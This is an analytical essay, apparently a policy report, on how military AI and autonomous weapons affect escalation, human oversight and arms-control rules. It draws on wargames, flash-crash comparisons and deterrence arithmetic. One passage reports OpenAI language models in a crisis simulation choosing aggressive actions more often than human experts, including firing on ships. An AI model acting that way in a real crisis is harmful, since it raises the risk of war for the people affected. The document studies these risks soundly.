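Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also argue that commanders who keep deferring to AI will lose the ability to judge for themselves. They draw on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Commanders develop this ability through education, experience and repeated practice, so software that takes away the practice is likely to weaken it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a similar argument about ethical decisions and calls the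 loss "moral deskilling".

The claim is plausible, but it rests on arguments, not measurements. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. This shows that a military skill can fade without practice, but the briefing attributed the decline to the choice of training, not the software.

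Civil aviation offers a closer parallel. In 2009 ice on Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that the crash raised concerns that automation had weakened pilots' skills by leaving them few chances to fly in difficult conditions. But the crew had also faced a barrage of cockpit warnings, and a single crash cannot show how much each problem contributed.

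Losing a skill does not always matter. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier, because the computer controls the takeoff more safely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue that putting a person in control can make an accident more likely.

Suppose that officers in regular practice get 90 per cent of 1,000 decisions right and so make 100 errors. Software makes only ten. Officers who have relied on it for years, however, would get just 60 per cent right on their own and make 400 errors. If the software is unavailable for a share *q* of the decisions, relying on it leads to fewer errors as long as:

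10 × (1 − *q*) + 400 × *q* < 100

This holds until the software is unavailable for about 23 per cent of decisions. The calculation makes the software look better than it is, though, because an enemy can choose when to jam it and will prefer to do so when good decisions matter most.

Today's senior commanders learned their trade before such software existed, so testing them now would not reveal the loss that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear. The loss would appear in officers who had used AI throughout their careers. Armies may also speed it up through their training and staffing decisions. According to Hawley, after the Patriot missile system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

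## Exchanges faster than leaders can follow

The captain of the Vincennes had only a few minutes, but he decided himself whether to fire. If both sides in a crisis let software respond to each other's moves, an exchange could end before anyone with authority hears of it. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Peter Singer lists machine speed, arms racing and miscalculation as three ways AI may already be making people more likely to go to war.

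### Three hundred moves in ten minutes

In an invented case, warships of two rival navies are shadowing each other. Each has a defence system that needs two seconds to detect what the other ship has done and respond. One ship's radar locks on to the other. The second ship's system jams the radar, the first system treats the jamming as preparation for an attack and launches drones, and so on. The leader who could stop this needs ten minutes to be briefed. In that time the two systems can make:

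600 ÷ 2 = 300 moves

How far the crisis has escalated by then depends on how strongly each system responds. Suppose designers on both sides have made every reply 5 per cent stronger than the move before it, which either government might consider firm but proportionate. After 50 moves, or 100 seconds, the replies are 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11 times as strong as the first move. If every reply is 5 per cent weaker instead, they fall to about 8 per cent of the first move's strength in the same time.

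Speed therefore removes the chance to notice a bad rule and change it, though it does not make a crisis worse by itself. At one move a day, the same 50 moves would take seven weeks, and somebody would probably step in. Neither government could find the danger by testing only its own system, because the danger depends on how both systems reply. If one side's replies are 5 per cent stronger and the other's 5 per cent weaker, the exchange hardly changes.

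Physical limits slow some exchanges down. A missile flying at one kilometre a second takes 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. If each side waits to see where a missile lands before it answers, there is time for only six moves in ten minutes. If two sides instead made 300 moves between them in ten minutes, a ship with 90 missiles that fired two at every turn would run out after 45 salvos, or three minutes. Six missile strikes could still start a war, but 300 moves are plausible only if most of them are electronic.

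Junichi Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in 2020, makes a similar distinction between fast and slow systems. Software that defends against cyberattacks or jamming has to respond at machine speed because the attacker's software does. Missile defences and the devices that protect armoured vehicles from rockets also have to respond that fast. Decision-support systems and loitering weapons, which circle until they find a target, leave people more time. Fukuda thinks faster systems generally carry a higher risk of escalation, but he makes exceptions for cases such as a ship shooting down an incoming missile, which kills nobody unless the ship has mistaken an airliner for a missile.

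### What the stock market comparison leaves out

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, fears a "flash war" that begins in the same way as the "flash crash" of May 2010. In that crash, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour, according to the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). The usual explanation is that trading programs reacted to one another without human intervention.

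Programs can together produce a result nobody ordered, even when each one follows its instructions. Trading firms keep their programs secret from competitors, as armed forces do with their systems, so nobody can test rival programs together beforehand.

But the trading programs were using exchanges that could halt all trading at once. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at a Chicago exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two navies have no operator above them who can halt both, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the related point that a market crash costs only money.

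Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A program can buy and sell the same shares all day, but missiles can be fired only once, so commanders have good reason to save them. Most automatic defences are also limited to a narrow task, such as stopping whatever is flying at the ship, and are not authorised to attack the enemy's ports in return. The market recovered partly because buyers saw that shares had become cheap. Governments can similarly steady a conflict if they decide that the first losses are not worth avenging, as Lin-Greenberg's players did when they lost only a drone.

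The 2010 crash is good evidence that automated systems can get out of control within minutes, but weak evidence of how often military systems would do so. Trading programs had interacted many times before the crash, whereas two countries' weapons may interact for the first time during a crisis.

### A blockade by one destroyer

RAND's 2020 wargame simulated a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Fukuda describes how the game unfolded.

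The American side first used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised China's commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China watched the exercise but took no other action.

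China's AI next directed a blockade of a single Japanese port by a single destroyer. The American players could not see the point. When the blockade failed, China used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot the aircraft down. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew out of range. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had gone on.

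RAND explained the escalation partly by who made the decisions and who was in danger. The United States and Japan mostly let people decide and sent machines to the front. RAND considered this mix less likely to lead to escalation, because people can stop to think and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. China left many decisions to AI while its crews were exposed to attack. RAND thought this was far more dangerous, because the machines could act before anyone intervened and their mistakes would kill people. But the allies' caution let China decide when to escalate.

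RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but in Fukuda's account misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The American players had time to think about the one-ship blockade and still did not understand it. China may have considered attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft a small step, but the allies eventually answered by killing a crew. The autonomous missile defences, among the fastest systems in the game, caused no incident.

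A single game also cannot separate the effect of the machines from that of the players. The two sides differed in their aims as well as in their mix of people and machines, and other players might have let the submarine go. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended more games.

### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, has run the same simulated crisis with many teams. The players' briefing, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), is set in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, and China has held exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group, Chinese fighters lock their weapons on to its ships, and somebody on a militia boat shoots at a helicopter. The American crews are overworked and cannot respond fast enough to so many threats.

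The group's commander asks permission to switch on an AI system that links the defences of all the ships. It can tell friend from foe, choose which threats to shoot at first and fire either by itself or only when a person approves. Firing by itself makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective. For example, if it could stop 14 of 20 incoming missiles with a person approving each shot, it would stop about 18 by itself. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis.

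Players act as senior officials advising the president, who wants them to protect American lives first, then protect the ships, and then avoid escalation. They can recommend several orders at once, from firing at nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs, and they decide how much to leave to the AI. *Human vs. Machine* randomly varied whether teams read that the AI had assessed threats with 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent accuracy in tests, and whether the crew had basic or thorough training.

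In the second round, the president has switched the system on regardless of the players' advice. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer linked to the system fires on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. In half of the scenarios, China then calls for calm as its boats withdraw. In the others, it claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and American intelligence reports that President Xi has secretly told officials that the time is ripe for reunification. The players then have to plan a response.

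The version published in October 2024 covers 107 national security experts, and a later version covers 214 in 48 teams. China's behaviour affected what the experts recommended, but neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect. A study of 48 teams could miss a modest effect, but accuracy ought to have a large one. In 300 incidents, a system that is 99 per cent accurate makes about three wrong assessments, and one that is 70 per cent accurate makes about 90. Even the better system would probably misjudge something within days, though not every wrong assessment leads to a shot.

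The game is useful mainly as evidence of how far officials would trust such a system and what they would do after it had killed someone. It cannot show how likely such an accident is, because the misfire was scripted. It also does not test a rapid exchange between machines, since the system fires in one incident and people on both sides then have time to think.

### The same crisis with language models

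The researchers also had three OpenAI language models play the American side. Each model wrote a discussion between six imaginary officials and then chose their actions, over 80 games for each version of the test. The experts and the models did not play against each other.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts, out of 21 | Aggressive in round two after an aggressive round one | Aggressive in round two after a de-escalatory round one |
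|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The percentages make everyone look warlike because the researchers counted almost every action in round two as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory. The differences between the rows are more informative. Experts who began cautiously were more likely than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to stay cautious.

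The number of actions on which a model matches the experts is a poor guide to safety, because the model can still differ on the one that starts a war. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it also ordered ships to fire at Chinese vessels more often than either of the other models, by 23 percentage points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI system more than the experts did, but only to pick targets for a person to approve. All three models were more inclined than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon.

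The imaginary officials rarely disagreed. When the researchers described all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly. A government using such a model to rehearse a crisis would therefore learn little about how a cabinet with a few hawks would behave. The researchers expected newer models to produce better discussions.

In autumn 2025 Keating took part in a later session in which staffers and China specialists in Washington played Chinese leaders. The Chinese navy in the game had a similar system that was 95 per cent accurate in tests. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* reports that every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script the system malfunctioned anyway, fired on an American ship and killed some of those aboard.

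This is encouraging, but the players were in no real danger, and they lost no ships because they were slow to approve a shot. Americans playing Chinese leaders also cannot tell us much about what Chinese leaders would do. Leaders would be most tempted to remove the human from the decision once many missiles were on their way, which did not happen in this scenario.

### Giving up control to deter an enemy

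Some strategists see an advantage in taking the next decision away from a leader. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, applied this to the Cuban Missile Crisis in a 2019 paper that Keating describes. In October 1962 President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade to stop Soviet military shipments to Cuba. Horowitz imagined Kennedy programming autonomous ships to fire on any vessel that crossed the blockade line. Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy would risk nuclear war might have believed the ships would fire.

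Suppose getting a ship through is worth 10 to the Soviet leaders, and coming under fire would cost them 100. If *p* is the chance that the Americans fire, sending the ship is worthwhile when:

10 × (1 − *p*) > 100 × *p*

That is true when *p* is below about 9 per cent. If the Soviet leaders think there is a 5 per cent chance that Kennedy would fire, they send the ship, but if they think there is a 95 per cent chance that a machine would fire, they keep it in port and no shots are needed.

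But the machine also meets ships that are not trying to break the blockade. Suppose it has 40 such encounters and a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake in each. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

More effective deterrence does not reduce that number. If the Soviet leaders judged Kennedy correctly, he would have faced only a 5 per cent chance of a clash by keeping control himself, although the ship would probably have got through. If the machine made only one mistake in 1,000 encounters, the chance of an accident over the 40 encounters would fall to about 4 per cent, and the blockade would hold. The case for delegation therefore depends heavily on an error rate that nobody can measure accurately before a crisis.

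Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" pressures the opponent through this danger of an accident. Every day of the blockade brings more encounters, which gives both governments more reason to settle. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies Schelling's image of a "little black box" that starts a war automatically if certain conditions are met. The more automatic the box is, the less an enemy gains by testing its owner's resolve. Johnson adds that leaders may lose less face by backing away from a machine than by giving in to a rival's will.

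Johnson nevertheless thinks the danger outweighs any bargaining advantage. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to see the other side as more disciplined and coordinated than it is. A leader with both biases would underestimate the chance of an accident and mistake an accident on the enemy's side for a deliberate act. He acknowledges that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation.

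### When an enemy would believe the machine

If a leader can switch the machine off at any moment, the enemy can still hope that the leader will back down. But the off switch is also the best protection against a malfunction, so a government has to give up some safety to make the threat more convincing. Keeping a human on the loop preserves the safety but makes the threat much less convincing, unless the enemy thinks the machine will fire before the human can react.

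To be deterred, the enemy also has to know that the machine is on, but it cannot see the other side's software settings. Players in RAND's wargame changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. When the Japanese and US players did this around the Senkaku Islands, the Chinese players only watched. They might have been deterred, unimpressed or unaware of the change. A government could let its rival inspect the software, but that would help the rival defeat it.

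Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system, became widely known in the West only after the Cold War, and this secrecy would have limited its value as a deterrent. Accounts of how it worked differ. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes sensors that looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the system found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so even this "Dead Hand" left the last step to a person. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated nuclear launch authority to subordinates in some circumstances.

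Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They gave British members of parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. The threat was vague, explicit with people in control of the launch, or explicit with an automated launch. Participants found both kinds of explicit threat more credible than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples gave some evidence that automation added to the effect, but the results were inconsistent.

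An automated threat also had drawbacks for the country making it. Compared with a vague threat, it made the public see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to support military spending. Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident than one under human control, but the members of parliament did not. Since politicians would have to respond, an enemy might gain less from the fear of accidents than Schelling's theory suggests.

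The respondents read a written scenario, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to automation they know about than of how a government would convince them it exists. It also concerns nuclear weapons, for which delegation is least likely, and Singer doubts that any government will let a machine launch them. Automatic fire from ships or air defences is a more realistic threat because armed forces already have such systems for protection, and a rival has better reason to believe that someone would switch them on.

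Finally, the enemy must know what will trigger the machine and trust that it will not fire otherwise. Deterrence works only if ships that stay behind the line are safe. If the machine might attack them anyway, the enemy has less to lose by crossing the line and more reason to destroy the machine first.

### What leaders do with a pause

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that this system did not use machine learning. Newer software would have its own weakness, because its designers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks for lack of real ones. If a government trusted the software completely, it might not keep an officer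 on watch, or the officer might defer to the software.

A pause also lets people reconsider what an order or an attack means. During the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, which could not contact Moscow. Its captain came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. In Horowitz's hypothetical autonomous blockade, software with no fear of nuclear war would have handled such ambiguous incidents. After the crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, but leaders can use one only if they have time to talk before the next move.

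Leaders often signal restraint by holding back, for example by turning a ship round or leaving an attack unanswered. A person may recognise this as an offer, but software built to detect threats may record only that the ship has moved. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate. Johnson thinks leaders will find it especially hard to signal that they are determined but will hold fire for now. In Payne's simulated crises, no language model chose a concession.

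Leaders can lose time to pause even if they haven't given a machine permission to fire. Stephen Herzog, who ran the experiment on civilian deaths and support for strikes, described to Keating a scenario in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventional long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but China could then have seconds rather than minutes to work out whether the attack is nuclear, which would also leave less time for signals and restraint.

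More time does not guarantee that leaders will understand each other. An article from the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2023) warned that the United States and China still did not fully understand each other's deterrent signals. Restraint can also invite an attack. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team each handled a Taiwan crisis for the United States. The humans gave up two small islands but escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down against the humans but invaded Taiwan when it faced the more cautious AI team. This was only one comparison, but it suggests that a pause helps mainly if leaders use it to send a signal the other side understands.

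Faster software can also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need 12 minutes to confirm the warning, which leaves the leader 18 minutes to decide. If software confirms it in two minutes, the leader has 28. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) is among the analyses that describe this possible benefit. The gain lasts only if the software is right and nobody uses the saved minutes to act sooner. Johnson expects competition to use them up, because AI that speeds up one side's analysis also speeds up the war.

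*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the Cold War stayed cold because governments succeeded in de-escalating, and that the underlying risk was high. If that is right, losing the pauses in an exchange could be dangerous even if AI never causes an additional crisis. Suppose there are 20 serious crises over several decades and leaders have a 99 per cent chance of defusing each one. The chance of defusing all of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. If faster exchanges lower the chance for each crisis to 95 per cent, the chance of defusing all 20 falls to about 36 per cent.

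According to the same study, AI in smaller conflicts is somewhat likely to raise the chance of a war between great powers. But the study does not rule out strong counterarguments: leaders have defused dangerous crises before, and AI may help them manage the next one.

Horowitz argues that governments will be more tempted to give up the pause if they are less confident in their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait to find out whether a warning is real, but one that expects to lose its missiles in the first few minutes has a reason to automate its response, even if it knows that the software makes mistakes.

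## Rules meant to keep people in control of escalation

Most rules on military AI apply to the moment when a weapon picks a target and fires. They can restrain a machine that attacks by itself, but they do much less to restrain a leader who goes to war because the likely losses look small, or an officer who approves whatever the software proposes.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. Its revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define that phrase. The directive allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions and does not require a person to approve each shot.

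NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. That is true only if a person who switches the weapon on and then does nothing more counts as "in the loop".

The conditions are still substantial. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before forces receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that trained operators can switch it off.

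Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive made approval easier by clarifying the process. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

For escalation, the exemptions matter more than the approval process. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Patriot and Aegis are used for this kind of defence, and both have been involved in disasters. The directive does not cover software that attacks or defends computer networks. Oversight is therefore lightest where the two sides can exchange attacks fastest. One reason for exempting defensive weapons is that a missile may get through if the defence has to wait for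 permission to fire. Exempt weapons must still pass tests, and the directive calls for testing against "adaptive adversaries", but testers cannot run a rival navy's secret software against their own.

A drone that may attack any tank of a certain model is an autonomous weapon under the directive. A drone that chooses which tanks to hit within a formation selected by an operator is only semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which is when leaders will feel the most pressure to skip it.

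The directive covers only weapons, and in practice the Pentagon has applied it to drones and missiles, not to targeting software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should include any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without an operator. That would close a gap in the directive, but it would not have affected the strike on the school in Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision.

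A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording covers AI advice that a person then approves. The bill's effect would depend on what the Pentagon chooses to put in the guidelines.

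### Who sets the limits

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier, tried to set its own limits on how the Pentagon used its models. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of those models in an autonomous weapon. The government then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

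Anthropic's limit would have barred the use of Claude in weapons that choose their own targets. It did not stop Claude from helping staff choose and rank targets in Iran, because people approved those strikes. A company's refusal also binds only that company, and the Pentagon can turn to another supplier.

The dispute was partly about who should make such decisions. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and an army whose supplier can switch off its software during a war has a serious weakness. But a model's developers may understand how it fails better than its users do.

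In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump sided firmly with the government. The memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault after delivery would therefore have to persuade officials to stop using the model.

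The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would satisfy the requirement.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the danger of revising the autonomous weapons policy hastily. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

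Congress could put many of the safeguards into law, where a defence secretary could not remove them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a repository of failures and near misses. After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators could use these records to learn why the software proposed a building as a target. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would check these systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

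A related bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons. But armed forces want these weapons partly because they can keep operating when an enemy jams the link to their operators, and nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its link. If the Pentagon took the phrase literally, it would have to stop using autonomous weapons where links are jammed, which is one of their main uses.

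Written rules also do little if staff don't follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) cites an October finding by a congressional watchdog. Officials told the watchdog that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines.

### Promises between governments

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not cover the warnings and advice that reach a leader first. A president could keep the promise and still launch because software had mistaken an exercise for an attack. Keating makes a similar point about the Chinese ship in the Middle East, where people made the decisions but relied on a false report that an analyst had produced using AI.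 The agreement also leaves out conventional weapons, which started every exchange of fire in RAND's wargame.

The Senate committee's draft would write a similar ban into American law, forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

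In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

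An unwritten promise is easy to deny, but the wording Bessent described would be weak even in a treaty, because "involved" could mean approving each target or just switching on a weapon that then chooses its own targets. People were involved in the strike on Minab at every level, from those handling the database to the president. A useful agreement would have to specify the decision, the person who makes it and what that person has to know.

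The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more specific about people's role. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. They agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, to train users to be less prone to automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It isn't legally binding, and nobody verifies that governments follow it.

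No treaty in force specifically regulates autonomous weapons. A UN group of government experts has discussed them in Geneva since 2017, and its latest mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government with a large autonomous weapons programme can block a rule it dislikes. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so even a strict ban would leave armies free to use remotely piloted drones and software that recommends targets.

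### What approval cannot change

Requiring a person to approve every strike does not stop uncrewed aircraft from lowering the threshold for using force. Nearly all the evidence that they lower it comes from remotely piloted drones, whose weapons a person already fires. For example, the officers who told Lin-Greenberg they would launch a drone raid were recommending an operation with humans in the loop throughout.

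In the factory raid, uncrewed aircraft made the attack worth ordering by cutting its expected costs to 20, and approval by a person does not raise them again. Suppose the rule slows the attack so much that the chance of success falls from 60 to 50 per cent:

0.5 × 100 − 20 = +30

The rule may improve the leader's choice of targets, but it won't make the leader less willing to start an attack.

In April 2026 Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E, and the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS cites this example and concludes that it makes economic and moral sense to send machines to the most dangerous places. That is a strong argument for protecting aircrews, but a leader who sends machines no longer has to consider the risk to a crew, or the effort of rescuing them, before ordering an attack.

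A rule raises the threshold for using force only if it binds the people who decide whether to fight. Congress could apply the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution to any campaign of air strikes, whether or not it puts American troops in danger, which would have ruled out the Obama administration's argument about Libya. A legislature could also require an independent estimate of civilian harm before it authorises a campaign. A leader who had to count that harm would have called off the uncrewed factory raid too. Such rules could delay a justified intervention, but they govern the decision to use force, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies only after somebody has decided to build or use a weapon.

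### Limits a commander can set

Limiting where and for how long an autonomous weapon can operate reduces accidents even if its software gets no better. Suppose a weapon encounters one civilian vehicle an hour for every 10 square kilometres it patrols, and mistakenly attacks one in every 1,000 vehicles it encounters. If it patrols a 10-kilometre radius for five hours, it encounters about 157 vehicles, and the expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.16. If the commander limits it to a 5-kilometre radius for one hour, it encounters about eight vehicles, and the expected number falls to 0.008, a twentieth as many. A commander can also know a small area better and check it shortly before the attack. These limits don't help if the enemy regards the loss of the intended target as a major escalation.

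Commanders can also limit which targets a system may attack on its own. It might fire at drones and missiles by itself but need a person's approval to fire at anything with a crew. People would then control the step at which the first deaths occur, which was the turning point in RAND's wargame. Officers could also keep looking for innocent explanations when a crewed aircraft strays. But the system would have to distinguish crewed targets from uncrewed ones, and a Patriot system misidentified a Tornado, a crewed jet, as a missile.

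A required pause would address exchanges that escalate too fast for leaders to follow. In the invented case of the two warships, each reply was 5 per cent stronger than the move before it. If one ship's system must wait for a person after ten moves, the replies will have reached 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 times the strength of the first move, instead of 11 times after 50 moves. One navy can introduce the pause by itself, because a rival system that only reacts will then have nothing to react to. If the rival is attacking on purpose, however, the pause gives it time, so the rule should apply to attacks on the other side's ships and bases but not to shooting down incoming missiles.

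False intelligence calls for a different remedy, applied when the report is written. Armed forces could require every report that relies on AI to identify which parts came from a machine, where the evidence came from and how likely the conclusion is to be right. A commander who had read that the crates on the invented ship had a 34 per cent chance of holding missile parts would have let the ship pass. The figure would mislead if the software's estimates were poor, so staff would also have to record how often conclusions rated at, say, 80 per cent turned out to be true. Palantir and the military have since changed Maven to flag inconsistent intelligence, which is a step in this direction. Better estimates would not remove a commander's appetite for risk, or stop rivals with different secret information from disagreeing about who would win.

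Training is aimed at officers who approve recommendations too readily. Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to certify that weapon operators have been trained to exercise judgement, but this doesn't cover staff who approve targets on Maven, who arguably need the training more. The West Point cadets' resistance to bad advice is encouraging, although it doesn't prove that training was the cause. Even an officer trained to recognise automation bias may have no chance to check a recommendation with only 72 seconds for each decision.

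Hotlines help after something has gone wrong. The channel for AI incidents could let one government tell the other that a weapon had malfunctioned before the other retaliated. The trouble is that a government which had attacked on purpose might make the same call. Suppose the victim at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. A rival who made a mistake would always call, and one who attacked deliberately would call 80 per cent of the time. After the call, the chance that it was an accident is:

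0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 per cent

The call has hardly changed the chance that this was an accident. But the caller could also hand over the weapon's records and ground every other weapon of that type. If a government that had made a mistake would always do this, and a deliberate attacker would do it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of an accident rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 91 per cent. The records that the Senate committee wants the Pentagon to keep could therefore make a hotline far more useful, though a military will hesitate to show a rival how its weapons choose targets.

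Direct calls between defence leaders also work only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

### Speed and rivals who ignore the rules

Critics of strict limits argue that slow armies lose. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," Hegseth told a Senate hearing, according to Good Morning America (2026), and he named the targeting cycle as one area where AI provides an advantage. CSIS argues that people will not be able to process the amount of data or keep up with the pace of future fighting. In the example based on the Hoover Institution's crisis game, requiring a person to approve each shot would let about four more of 20 incoming missiles hit the navy, which would probably drop the rule on the first day of a war.

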